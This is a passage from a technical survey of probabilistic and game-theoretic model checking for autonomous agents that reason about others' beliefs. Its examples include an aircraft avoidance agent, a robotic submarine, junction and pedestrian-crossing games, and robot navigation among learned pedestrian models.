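The second formula removes the conflict by suspending the left-turn rule while something is approaching. All three properties held as long as the sensor was perfect.

Webster and colleagues then gave the aircraft a sensor that recognises an approaching object 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that the aircraft takes evasive action whenever an object is approaching. This is lower than 0.95 presumably because one flight can include several approaches, and a single miss breaks the rule. The probability of catching every approach would be 0.95² = 0.90 with two approaches and 0.86 with three. The certification standard they cite allows a single failure with catastrophic consequences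 no more than once in a billion flying hours.

The Gwendolen agent has 36 plans and covers a whole flight, from taxiing to landing. Its properties refer to the beliefs of `exec`, the part of the program that makes the decisions. The rule for head-on approaches became:

`G (B(exec, approaching) => B(exec, direction(right)))`

The agent satisfied this and the belief versions of the other two rules. (In the published formula for taxiing, a stray negation reverses the meaning.) The researchers also planted a realistic mistake to see whether the method would catch it. They removed the priority that avoiding a collision normally has over navigation, so the aircraft began to turn right to avoid the object and then turned left to get back on course. AJPF found the fault when it checked the rule for head-on approaches.

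They also gave the agent beliefs about the other aircraft's intentions. Suppose the other aircraft drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left. Since it is facing the opposite way, its left is the agent's right, and an agent that followed the rule would turn into its path. A sensible pilot would turn left instead. The new version of the sensor unit reports not only that an object is approaching but also which way it intends to turn, and the agent has extra plans for responding to this. The amended property for one case is:

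`G (B(uav, approaching) & B(uav, intention(right)) => B(uav, direction(right)))`

A matching property covers an intention to turn left, and another requires the agent to turn right, as the rule says, if the intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three properties.

The study thus covers an agent that acts on its beliefs about another agent, but these formulas refer only to beliefs. If the sensor failed completely, the agent would never believe that anything was approaching, and the rule for head-on approaches would hold in every run, including those that end in a collision. The PRISM model measures the effect of a bad sensor but does not represent beliefs. Because the two results come from different models, they cannot show how often the agent flies on because it wrongly believes that the way is clear.

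A mistake about intentions could be worse. Suppose a gust causes the wing to drop and the other pilot then turns right, as the rule requires. The agent, believing that the other aircraft will turn left, turns left itself, and both aircraft move to the same side. The amended properties would still be true. To catch this error, the model would need the other pilot's real intention as well as the agent's belief about it, and a joint property such as:

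`P<=0.001 [ F (B(uav, intention(left)) & !really_left) ]`

PRISM could compute this from a model with both, and the later export was made for this kind of query. Still, checking only the beliefs isolates the part of the system that replaces the pilot, and established methods can deal with the sensors separately.

SPIN and PRISM checked each rule in milliseconds, while AJPF took minutes or hours. But when a check fails, AJPF also shows what the agent believed and intended at that moment, which helps a programmer find the cause.

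### Turning a BDI program into an MDP

AJPF needs a second tool to handle probabilities, and its agents either believe something or don't. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) addresses both limits in one language. It starts from CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a compact BDI language whose agents can also retry failed goals and switch to backup plans, and defines the language's meaning as an MDP.

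Each state of the MDP consists of the events still to be handled, the agent's beliefs and its partly completed intentions. The agent must choose which event to take up, which plan to use for it and which intention to advance, and each option becomes an action of the MDP. When the agent acts in the world, for instance by opening a door, the result is random, with probabilities that the programmer supplies. In an earlier version, the researchers fixed these three choices by hand, for example by taking the intentions in turn. Leaving them open lets PRISM search for the best policy.

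To generate the MDP, the method represents each state as a bigraph, a diagram in which shapes can contain other shapes and lines can connect any of them. For example, the belief base is a shape that contains one shape for each belief. Each rule turns one pattern of shapes into another. If the choice is between two rules with weights 3 and 1, they apply with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A program called BigraphER applies the rules from the initial state until it has found all reachable states, then passes the MDP to PRISM. A tool called CAN-verify translates the agent program automatically, so the programmer does not see any of these steps. It also accepts questions in English if they follow its exact wording.

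An agent holds its beliefs as epistemic states, which score the evidence for and against each statement. If the evidence for a statement scores 4 and the evidence against it scores 3, the agent believes it. If the scores are tied, the agent believes neither the statement nor its opposite. A new report adds to one of the scores, so reports strengthen or weaken a belief, and their order does not matter.

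Adding points to these scores corresponds to multiplying odds, so with suitable numbers the scores behave much like Bayes' rule in its odds form, although they are not probabilities. Suppose each point multiplies the odds by 1.32. In the junction example, vehicle A's initial odds of 4 to 1 that B is yielding become 5 points for yielding. Seeing B slow triples the odds, which adds 4 points for yielding, and seeing it keep its speed divides the odds by 7, which adds 7 points against. After "keeps speed, slows", the score is 9 to 7, so A believes that B is yielding. The exact probability was 0.632, so the scores give the correct result for a threshold of 0.5. If A should believe that B is yielding only when the probability is at least about 0.9, the programmer can start the score against yielding at 7 instead of 0.

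Archibald and colleagues chose scores over a POMDP because, they argue, uncertainty cannot always be expressed as an exact probability, for example when information is ambiguous, and solving a POMDP often takes too much computation for large problems. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the points, and a score of 9 to 7 cannot be tested against frequencies. Calibration therefore cannot be checked unless the programmer ties the points to probabilities, as above.

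### The submarine example

In their main example, a robotic submarine has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and report back. It can do each task at one of three depths. Going deeper gives it a better view of the seabed but makes it more likely that seaweed will foul the thruster. The probabilities of success are:

| Task | Shallow | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the pipeline | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
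| Survey it and keep the thruster working | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Get the report through | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The submarine starts with scores of 3 to 1 that its thruster works, 0 to 3 that it has found the pipeline and 0 to 2 that it has sent the report. It surveys only if it believes that it has found the pipeline, and it reports only if it also believes that the thruster works. PRISM gave three results:

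- `Pmin=? [ F mission_success ]` is 0.
- `Pmax=? [ F mission_success ]` is 0.81.
- `Pmax=? [ F (pipe_found & thruster_functional & report_sent) ]` is 0.73, where the three labels stand for beliefs.

The best policy is to scan deep, then survey and report from shallow water. It succeeds at the first two tasks with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The program counts the mission as a success once the submarine has tried to send its report, whether or not the report gets through. The third query also includes the belief that the report got through, which lowers the probability to 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. An engineer who looked only at "mission success" would overestimate how often the operators receive a report.

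Archibald and colleagues explain the minimum of 0 by saying that the submarine may scan from too far away and miss the pipeline. But the scores suggest that a shallow scan never leads to a survey, even in the 40% of cases in which it works. A successful shallow scan adds only 3 points, which ties the score at 3 all, and the submarine does not form a belief from a tie. With one more point for a shallow scan, the minimum would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The initial scores matter as much as the points for a scan. The published program lists an alternative start in which the thruster's score is 3 to 4. The submarine would then not believe that its thruster works, no plan would apply, and even the best policy would have no chance of success.

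CAN-verify took 170 seconds to build this model and less than a second to answer the third query. In a second example, where a drone surveys patches of land for flooding, the build time rose exponentially with the number of patches, from seconds to hours.

In the drone example, the researchers mention that image recognition may mistake a mountain pond for a flood, but the model has no variable that records whether a patch is flooded. Photographing a patch yields evidence of flooding with probability 0.8. The drone's beliefs therefore change at random, and there are no facts to compare them with. The model can be used to check belief properties, but not the joint property "the drone reports a flood that isn't there".

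A programmer could add the missing facts to the belief base as extra entries and make sure that none of the agent's plans refer to them. The verification results would then need more care, because PRISM might return a policy that depends on these hidden facts, as with the car in the fog. In the published version, the state contains only what the agent has stored, so the agent can carry out any policy that PRISM finds.

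### Programs that test degrees of belief

In a belief program, the agent's degrees of belief appear in the program itself. Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque proposed such programs in 2015 as an extension of GOLOG, a language for controlling robots through logical descriptions of their actions. Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, use the example of a robot looking for coffee along a line. The robot starts at position 0 and the coffee is at position 2:

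```
while B(hpos = 2) < 1 do
    east(1) | sensecoffee
endWhile
```

Until the robot is certain that it has reached the coffee, it either moves east or uses its coffee sensor, and the bar leaves the choice between them open. Movement and sensing are both unreliable, and the robot updates its probabilities for its position after each step.

Properties combine the probability operator of PCTL with degrees of belief. Liu and Lakemeyer give two examples, which in the notation used above are roughly:

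- `P>0.5 [ F<=2 B(hpos=2)=1 ]`: with probability above 0.5, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee.
- `P>=1 [ F B(hpos=2)=1 ]`: with probability 1, it becomes certain of this eventually.

Each formula contains two kinds of probability. P is the true probability of a run, which depends on how the robot's motors and sensors actually work. B is the probability the robot believes, which depends on its own model of them and may be wrong. In PRTL*, agents can be wrong only about each other's goals and intentions, but a robot running a belief program can also be wrong about its own sensor.

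*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes a robot with this problem. When the robot tries to move one unit, it moves with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put. Its sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at the right place and 0.1 one unit away. The robot believes that its sensor is perfect and that its starting position is equally likely to have been 0 or 1.

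Suppose the robot is really at position 0, tries to move east once and then uses its sensor. After the move, it assigns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to positions 0, 1 and 2. If the sensor detects coffee, the robot rules out 0 and 1 and becomes certain that it is at 2. This belief is always false, because the robot can actually be no further than position 1. It reaches position 1 with probability 0.5, and the sensor then gives a false alarm with probability 0.1, so the robot becomes certain within two steps with probability 0.05.

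The 2022 paper's first sample property requires that the robot become certain within two steps with probability at least 0.05. Under this sequence of steps, the property holds only because of false alarms. The paper's property language cannot express that the robot is certain but wrong, because its basic statements may refer only to beliefs, not to the robot's real position. The underlying model does contain the real position, so a version of the language that allowed `B(hpos=2)=1 & hpos!=2` would cover joint properties of belief and position.

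Running a belief program produces an MDP whose states record the actions so far and the part of the program still to run. A policy must make the same choice in any two states where the robot has the same beliefs. This requirement serves the same purpose as uniformity in PETL, except that the robot may use everything its beliefs retain from the past. The MDP generally has infinitely many states, and no algorithm can verify every belief program.

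### Beliefs about other agents

None of these approaches derives what one agent believes about another from a model of the other's mind, as PRTL* does. The programmer has to write such beliefs as ordinary facts and decide what changes them:

| Approach | Form of a belief | Belief about another agent | Nested belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | Stored or not | A fact, such as `intention(left)` | Only as a further fact |
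| vGOAL | Stored or not | A fact, such as "robot 1 has reserved location 6" | Only as a further fact |
| CAN | Evidence for and against | A scored statement | Only as a further scored statement |
| Belief programs | Probability | A variable with a probability distribution | Only about the agent's own beliefs |

Webster and colleagues suggest that an agent could hold a nested belief such as "air traffic control believes that I am taxiing". As a stored fact, this is only a name that the programmer has chosen. Nothing connects it to what air traffic control believes, and the agent will go on believing it until some plan removes it. But if air traffic control is also a BDI program, the checker can read both sets of beliefs and compare them:

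`F (B(uav, atc_believes_taxiing) & !B(atc, taxiing(uav)))`

This formula describes runs in which the aircraft is wrong about what the controller believes. A programmer can write any mistake into stored beliefs, including some errors of this kind that PRTL* cannot represent.

In CAN, a nested belief would have its own scores. Archibald and colleagues assume that statements are independent, so evidence that the van expects the car to go would not make the car more confident that the van will yield. The programmer would have to add points to both statements. Belief programs avoid this problem because a joint probability distribution can link the van's expectation to its next move. But their logic has a single B operator with no agent's name attached, so the van's expectation would be another hidden variable, like the position of the coffee.

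## What changes when the other agents have goals and expectations of their own?

In most of the models so far, the other agent follows fixed probabilities. That is reasonable for a van whose behaviour doesn't depend on the car, but it fails when the driver watches the car and adjusts.

Suppose a car and a van reach a junction at the same moment, and each must either go or wait. In the following invented payoffs, the car's comes first:

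| | Van goes | Van waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −10, −10 (crash) | 2, 1 |
| Car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 (standstill) |

In the records, vans go in half of such encounters, so the modeller writes 0.5 into the transition function of an MDP. Going is then worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 10 = −4 to the car, and waiting is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. The best policy is therefore always to wait, and the checker predicts a standstill in half of all encounters. But the vans in the records met human drivers. Once van drivers learn that this car always waits, they will always go. Following the policy therefore changes the probability from 0.5 to 1 and makes the model wrong, even though the checker solved it correctly.

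Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems*, found this weakness in a real design for sharing local electricity, in which each household postpones some of its jobs when the price of power exceeds a limit. Simulations had shown that this cut peak demand and costs if every household followed the rule. Chen and colleagues let households choose whether to follow it, in a model with up to seven households and 6.2 million states. One household, or a small group, could do better by ignoring the limit than any larger group could by cooperating. They then let the network manager cancel one job whenever the cost exceeded the limit, and full cooperation became the best option.

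### Stochastic games and rPATL

A stochastic game keeps the states and random transitions of an MDP but has several players, each with its own actions. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. In a concurrent game, the players choose simultaneously, and the transition function gives how likely each next state is for each combination of actions.

Whether the agents move in turn or at the same time can decide the result. In the earlier example of the car in the fog, suppose the van also picks its side and is trying to hit the car. In a turn-based game where the car moves first, the van sees the car's choice and the probability of a collision is 1. If the van moves first, the probability is 0. In a concurrent game, the car can pick its side by tossing a coin, which keeps the probability at 0.5 whatever the van does. Players in concurrent games may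 therefore need to randomise, whereas a player trying to reach a target in a turn-based game always has a best strategy that picks one fixed action in each state.

Chen and colleagues also introduced rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. It puts a group of players in front of PCTL's probability operator. The formula `<<C>> P>=q [ ψ ]` is true if the players in group C have strategies that make ψ happen with probability at least q, whatever the other players do. For the junction:

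- `<<car>> P>=1 [ G !crash ]` is true, because the car can wait.
- `<<car>> P>=0.5 [ F car_through ]` is false, where `car_through` means that the car has crossed ahead of the van without a crash. The van can always go.
- `<<car,van>> P>=1 [ F car_through ]` is true, because together they can arrange it.

To check such a formula, PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, treats the group as one player and everyone else as a single opponent with the opposite aim. In a turn-based game, the highest probability the group can guarantee of reaching a target satisfies the same equations as in an MDP, except that in states the opponent controls, the equations take the minimum over actions instead of the maximum.

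In a concurrent game, the checker builds a table for each state, with a row for each of the group's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. Each entry is the expected value of the next state under that pair of actions. Linear programming then finds the random mix of the group's actions that guarantees the highest expected value. The checker repeats this for every state until the values converge.

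The players see the whole state in these games, so their strategies need not be uniform. Parker notes that there has been much less work on partial observability for stochastic games than for MDPs.

### From the worst case to equilibrium

A worst-case check assumes the van would accept a crash to stop the car getting through. Real drivers have their own goals, including avoiding a crash. A Nash equilibrium accounts for these goals. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

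The junction has three equilibria. In two of them, one vehicle goes and the other waits. In the third, each goes with probability 2/13, which makes going and waiting equally good for both. They then crash with probability (2/13)², or about 2.4%.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, added equilibria to rPATL and PRISM-games. In their main example, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid, and each heads for the corner where the other started. They crash if they land on the same square. When a robot moves, it veers off in a neighbouring direction with probability 0.25. The worst-case and equilibrium queries for reaching a goal without a crash are:

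`<<rbt1>> Pmax=? [ !crash U goal1 ]`

`<<rbt1:rbt2>>max=? ( P[ !crash U goal1 ] + P[ !crash U goal2 ] )`

The colon in the second query separates players with different aims. The checker looks for an equilibrium at which the sum of the two probabilities is highest.

| Grid | Robot 1, worst case | Each robot, at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

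With no time limit, two robots that both want to arrive can avoid each other, and robot 1 reaches its goal with probability 1 if robot 2 cooperates. Assuming that robot 2 is hostile lowers this probability by almost nine percentage points on the smallest of these grids. A deadline makes it harder for the robots to avoid each other. On grids with an odd number of squares per side, they risk meeting in the middle if both take the diagonal. When there is a little time to spare, the best equilibrium sends one robot along the diagonal and the other on a longer route. Swapping the robots gives an equally good equilibrium, so each robot needs to know which equilibrium they are using. If both take the diagonal because each expects the other to go round, their strategies no longer form an equilibrium.

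PRISM-games computes these values much as it computes the worst case, except that each cell of a state's table holds two payoffs, and an SMT solver finds the table's equilibria. The tool selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and breaks ties in favour of player 1. At the junction, it would choose the equilibrium in which player 1 goes, but this follows a convention of the software that the van's driver doesn't know.

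The 2020 method handles two groups of players with different aims, and *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends it to more than two. Parker also describes correlated equilibria, in which all the players base their choices on a random public signal, such as a traffic light at a junction. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute and can share the benefits more evenly.

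### Payoffs that depend on expectations

In an equilibrium, each player acts as if it expected the strategies that the others actually use, so beliefs are involved only indirectly. In a psychological game, payoffs also depend on expectations. For example, a driver who has to brake for a pedestrian may mind more if she was sure that the pedestrian would wait. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proposed such games in 1989, and economists have used them to study trust, fairness and regret. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added support for them to PRISM-games in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024).

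The players' beliefs form a hierarchy:

- A first-order belief is a probability distribution over the other players' strategies.
- A second-order belief is a distribution over the others' strategies and their first-order beliefs, taken together.
- A belief of order k + 1 is a distribution over the others' strategies and all their beliefs up to order k.

A second-order belief covers other agents' strategies and beliefs together, so it can represent correlations between them. For example, a pedestrian may think that drivers who expect her to wait are also more likely to keep their speed. An agent's beliefs must be coherent, meaning that what its second-order belief implies about strategies agrees with its first-order belief, and likewise for each higher order. Each agent also assumes that every other agent's beliefs are coherent.

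A psychological equilibrium consists of a set of strategies and a set of beliefs that meet two conditions:

1. The beliefs match the strategies. Each player is certain of the strategies that the others use, certain that the others are certain too, and so on without end.
2. With the beliefs held fixed, no player could raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy.

The first condition makes the infinite hierarchy of beliefs manageable. At equilibrium, beliefs of every order reduce to the same list of action probabilities, so the modeller can write the payoffs as formulas in those probabilities. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) states that the only hierarchies that need checking are those in which the players have common belief in the strategies being tested.

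This example shows how second-order beliefs can affect an outcome. Player 1 submits a proposal, which goes to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 3 always rejects. Player 2 likes to accept proposals from confident people, and does so if she thinks that player 1 puts the chance of acceptance above 1/6. She accepts if everyone expects her to, because player 1 then puts the chance at 1/2, and rejects if everyone expects her to reject, because player 1 then puts it at 0. In a third equilibrium, she accepts with probability 1/3, so player 1 puts the chance at exactly 1/6. The payoffs are the same throughout, so the outcomes differ only because the players' expectations differ.

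### A pedestrian and a car

In the traffic example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a car has right of way and either slows or keeps its speed, while a pedestrian either waits or crosses illegally. Let r be the probability that the car slows and c the probability that the pedestrian crosses. The constant μ measures how much the pedestrian fears a penalty. With the car's payoff first, the table simplifies to:

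| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows | c, 1 − r | 1 + c, 1 + r − μc |
| Car keeps speed | 2 − c, 2 − r | 1 − c, r − μc |

Averaging over what the other does, the car expects 2c from slowing and 2(1 − c) from keeping its speed. The pedestrian expects 2(1 − r) from waiting and 2r − μc from crossing. For μ = 2, there are three equilibria:

- The car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits.
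- The car slows and the pedestrian crosses.
- Both randomise. The car is indifferent when c = 1/2, and the pedestrian is then indifferent when r = 3/4.

In the last of these, the probability that the pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is keeping its speed is ½ × ¼ = 1/8. With a larger penalty μ, the pedestrian still crosses half the time, because c = 1/2 keeps the car indifferent, but the car slows more often, with probability ½ + μ/8. Once μ exceeds 4, there is no equilibrium with crossing, and the pedestrian always waits. Kwiatkowska and colleagues likewise found only the equilibrium with waiting at μ = 5.

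The choice of equilibrium matters for safety. At μ = 2, the first equilibrium has a total payoff of 4, the second has 2 and the third has 1.5. A tool that returned only the equilibrium with the highest total would report that the pedestrian never crosses and would omit the 1/8. Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoided this by computing the other equilibria too.

### The algorithm and its results

To solve a one-shot psychological game, the extended PRISM-games goes through every combination of actions that the players might use:

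1. It picks a set of actions for each player to use with positive probability.
2. It writes constraints saying that all the actions in a player's set give that player the same payoff, and that no other action gives more.
3. It passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which looks for probabilities that satisfy the constraints and maximise the total payoff.
4. It moves on to the next combination and keeps the best result.

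Two players with two actions each have 9 combinations, but with ten actions each they have more than a million. The probabilities also appear inside the payoffs, which makes the optimisation harder. In an ordinary game where only one player has a choice, the tool can ignore random strategies when it looks for the best equilibrium. But in one of the paper's psychological games, the only player with a choice is indifferent between two actions, and the total payoff is highest when that player picks the first with probability 0.45, because player 1 enjoys not knowing what will happen.

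For games with several rounds, the tool works backwards from the last round and solves a one-shot game in each state. This method requires that any beliefs affecting payoffs be about actions in the current state. The model can record past actions as ordinary variables, but it cannot include a driver who is still angry because a pedestrian did something unexpected one round earlier.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues did this for a repeated version of the crossing, with one counter for how often the car has slowed and another for how often the pedestrian has waited. Each counter registers an action only with a certain probability, which represents how attentive the players are. Ten rounds gave 506 states and took about a minute. As attention rose, the pedestrian crossed less often and the car slowed less often. There were too many equilibria to list, so the tool picked one at random in each state.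 The published figures are averages over ten such runs, so they indicate a trend but don't bound the probability of a dangerous crossing.

The extension is a prototype. The current release of PRISM-games, version 3.2.1, dates from January 2024, before the paper appeared.

### Reasoning in levels

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP in 2005. It is a POMDP whose hidden states include models of the other agents. A model of the van contains its payoffs, what it can observe and what it believes, possibly about the car. The car updates its beliefs about the hidden state with Bayes' rule, so it has to work out what the van would do under each model and how the van's own beliefs would change. The chain "I think that you think that I think" stops at a chosen depth and the agents' beliefs can disagree, whereas in an equilibrium the chain never ends but everybody's beliefs agree.

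The levels are easiest to see at the junction from the start of this section:

- At level 0, a vehicle doesn't reason about the other at all. Suppose that it goes half the time.
- At level 1, a vehicle assumes that the other is at level 0. Going is worth −4 and waiting 0.5, so it waits.
- At level 2, a vehicle assumes that the other is at level 1 and will therefore wait. Going is worth 2 and waiting 0, so it goes.

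A level-2 car and a level-1 van get through without trouble, but two level-1 vehicles wait for each other. Two level-2 vehicles crash because each is certain that the other will wait. Each reasons soundly from a wrong belief about how the other reasons.

More experience may not correct the mistake. Suppose a level-2 car assumes that every van is at level 0 or level 1, and watches a level-2 van go at one junction after another. Level-1 vans never go, so the car concludes that this van is at level 0 and will go half the time. It will never predict that the van always goes, because the car cannot model a van that reasons as deeply as itself.

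*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that is easier to compute. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others.) A vehicle at level k + 1 may either assume that everyone else is at level k, as above, or spread its belief over levels 0 to k using Poisson weights, with the weight of level j proportional to λ^j / j!, where λ is the average level in the population.

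The choice between the two affects what happens at the junction. With weights on both lower levels, a level-2 car gives level 0 a probability of 1/(1 + λ), so it expects the van to go with probability ½ · 1/(1 + λ). Going is the better choice only if this probability is below 2/13, which requires λ to be above 2.25. If the average level, λ, is 1, a level-2 car waits, and two such cars reach a standstill instead of crashing.

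The agent can also learn λ. It starts with a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b. After m rounds in which the other player used strategies of levels k1 to km, the estimate becomes (a + k1 + … + km) / (b + m). For example, with a = b = 2, the estimate starts at 1 and rises to 7/5 after three rounds at levels 2, 2 and 1. To use this formula, the agent must recognise the level behind each action, which is not always possible, because a van that goes could be at level 2, or at level 0 and acting at random.

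An agent that assumes the others all follow one known strategy faces an ordinary MDP. If it is unsure of their level, it faces a POMDP, which may be undecidable. Zhu and colleagues therefore solve the MDP for each level separately and choose the action with the best weighted average value. A known defect of this standard shortcut is that it treats the uncertainty as if it would vanish after the next step, so the agent never acts to gain information. For example, a car using it would not creep forward just to see how the van reacts.

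### What has been verified

| Approach | What the players believe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| rPATL, worst case | Not represented | Model checked in PRISM-games |
| rPATL, equilibrium | Implicitly, the others' true strategies | Model checked in PRISM-games |
| Psychological games, one round | Explicitly, the others' true strategies | Equilibria computed by a prototype |
| Psychological games, several rounds | The same, for current actions only | Solved on small models; reported crossing rates come from sampled equilibria |
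| Interactive POMDPs | Models of the others, to a fixed depth | A planning method, not a verification method |
| Zhu and colleagues | Levels of reasoning, with learned weights | Theory only; no experiments |

None of this work checks a joint property about false confidence, although PRTL*, which has no model checker, can express one over a stochastic game. Reasoning in levels could be combined with existing tools, because giving every vehicle a level fixes its policy and makes the whole system a Markov chain. Suppose 95% of vans are at level 1 and 5% at level 2, while the car is at level 2 and sure that every van is at level 1. The car always goes, so the probability that it goes while wrongly certain that the van will wait is 0.05. PRISM could compute this as it did for the earlier junction model.

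### Do real agents hold equilibrium beliefs?

One argument for using equilibrium is that it requires few assumptions about minds. The engineer does not have to choose a depth of reasoning or estimate what each driver thinks of the others, because the strategies determine the beliefs. An equilibrium is also stable, since a player who expects the others to follow it has no reason to deviate. If one company programs both robots on a grid, it can give each robot its strategy from the same equilibrium, and their expectations of each other will then be correct.

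There is some evidence from people too. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite experiments that reproduced the predictions of psychological games, and a study of a crossing where road users followed an equilibrium that went against Norwegian traffic law. The crossing study suggests that drivers and cyclists can settle into an equilibrium, but that it may differ from the official rules. A car programmed with those rules would then hold false beliefs about the other road users there.

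The main objection is that equilibrium assumes away the error that a safety engineer most needs to find. If beliefs match strategies by definition, a player can still be unlucky when the others randomise, but it cannot be wrong about how they choose. At the junction, the same payoffs lead to very different results:

| Assumption | What happens | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the highest total | One goes, the other waits | 0 |
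| Equilibrium in which both randomise | Each goes with probability 2/13 | 0.024 |
| Each expects the equilibrium that favours itself | Both go | 1 |
| Both reason at level 2 | Both go | 1 |

An equilibrium can also depend on the exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) extend PRISM-games to games in which the modeller knows only a range for each probability. They show that even if every game within those ranges has an equilibrium, there may be no set of strategies that is an equilibrium in all of them. Players who disagree slightly about the probabilities may therefore have no equilibrium in common.

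Reasoning in levels allows for mistaken beliefs, but its results depend on the assumed levels, as the 2.25 threshold shows. Finding out how deeply real drivers reason calls for models of people learned from data. Until that is done, an equilibrium value is best read as what well-coordinated agents could achieve. For a car that will meet strangers, the worst-case value is the safer guarantee, although at this junction the car can guarantee no crash only by waiting every time.

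## What if the agent's model of the others is wrong?

A model of people's behaviour can be learned from records of what they did instead of built from an engineer's guesses, but it can still be wrong, and a verified result holds only for the model. Suppose a person steps into a robot's path in 1% of encounters, but the model puts the probability at 0.5%. Over 100 independent encounters, the true chance of at least one such step is 63%, while the chance calculated from the model is 39%.

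### From recorded walks to an MDP

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, turned a learned model of pedestrians into an MDP and computed policies for a robot moving among them. They developed the work further in 2018, in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*. The data came from experiments in a virtual environment, where people walked along a pavement with three tasks: following the walkway, avoiding obstacles and collecting litter. The learned model has two parts:

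- Tables of scores. For each task, a table scores turning left, going straight and turning right, depending on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object.
- Weights for the tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the preferences behind it, estimates how much each task matters to people.

Adding up the weighted scores gives each move i a total x_i. The probability of the move is then

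P(i) = e^(x_i/τ) / Σ e^(x_j/τ), summing over the available moves j.

The temperature τ sets how much a person's choices vary. When τ is near zero, the person almost always makes the highest-scoring move, and when τ is high, the choice is close to random.

In an illustrative example from the 2016 paper, two obstacles are equally far away, one almost straight ahead and the other off to the left. The model assumes that only the nearest obstacle affects a person, so the prediction depends on which of the two counts as nearest:

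| Obstacle that counts | Left | Straight | Right | Probability of going straight at τ = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| To the left | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Such ties are rare on a real pavement but common on a grid. Junges and colleagues left the choice open as an action of the MDP, so the checker can compute the best and worst cases over all ways of breaking the ties. The same method could cover table entries based on too little data, although they used it only for ties.

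Each state records the person's square, the direction they face and which objects are still there. An 11 × 11 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints gave 94,000 states, while a 21 × 21 grid with four of each gave 6.4 million.

### Is the model of the pedestrian credible?

Before adding a robot, Junges and colleagues used the model checker to test the model itself. They put a person who cared only about following the waypoints on a 20 × 20 grid, and computed the minimum and maximum probability of reaching the far side. The gap between the two measures how much the open choices matter, and it was significant unless the temperature was high. The checks also revealed several faults:

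- Most runs took more than 30 steps to reach the target area. The simulated pedestrians weave about because the scores reward reaching a waypoint but do not penalise walking in circles.
- The probability of walking off the grid was often substantial, because the tables contain nothing about its edges.
- A few outlying entries in the tables caused strange behaviour in some layouts.

They add that a single temperature and a person without memory are rough approximations, and that the model quite likely contradicts some of the original experiments' findings. This is a good use of model checking even without a robot, because a table of scores can look reasonable entry by entry and still produce a pedestrian who walks in circles.

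### Adding the robot

The robot and the person alternate moves, and the robot can turn 90 degrees or go forward one square. They crash if they occupy the same square. The robot chooses its moves and an opponent makes the choices left open about the person, so the combined model is a stochastic game.

| Grid | Obstacles, litter, waypoints | States in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 1, 1, 2 | 2.5 million |
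| 8 × 8 | 2, 2, 3 | 16 million |
| 11 × 11 | 2, 2, 3 | 74 million |
| 16 × 16 | 2, 2, 7 | 3.1 billion |

The 2018 study could extract a policy for the first three of these games but not for the last. Building the 11 × 11 game in the form needed to extract a policy took up to 200 hours.

The most informative result comes from a simpler model, in which Junges and colleagues broke every tie with a fixed rule, turning the game into an MDP. They gave the robot two aims on an 8 × 8 grid, to cross without a crash within 10 steps and to do so within 30. One policy had a 92% chance of crossing safely within 10 steps and a 93% chance within 30, while another had chances of 90% and 99%. Accepting a slightly lower chance of a fast crossing therefore cuts the chance of failing to cross safely within 30 steps from 7% to 1%.

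These percentages depend on the tie-breaking rule, so they are not worst cases over what the person might attend to. They also depend on how people react to a robot, and there were no suitable data on that. Junges and colleagues tried two assumptions, that people ignore the robot and that they avoid it as they would a stationary obstacle. Neither covers a person who stops to see what the robot will do, or who steps in front of it expecting it to brake.

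The robot in this model always knows where the person is and has the right odds for each move, because its policy is optimal for the same MDP that generates the person's behaviour. If the real odds differ from the model's, the robot holds a false belief that no variable records. To check for such a belief, the engineer has to represent the robot's assumptions separately from the facts, as the junction model does with `prior` and `share`.

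### Two vehicles that each assume the other agrees

*Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu, 2023) makes this separation for several agents. In its main example, two cars approach a pedestrian crossing, one behind the other. A pedestrian moves on and off the crossing at random, with a probability p that each car has to estimate. The cars cannot communicate. Each takes its own estimate as the truth and assumes the other car has the same estimate and plans in the same way.

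The analysis has four steps:

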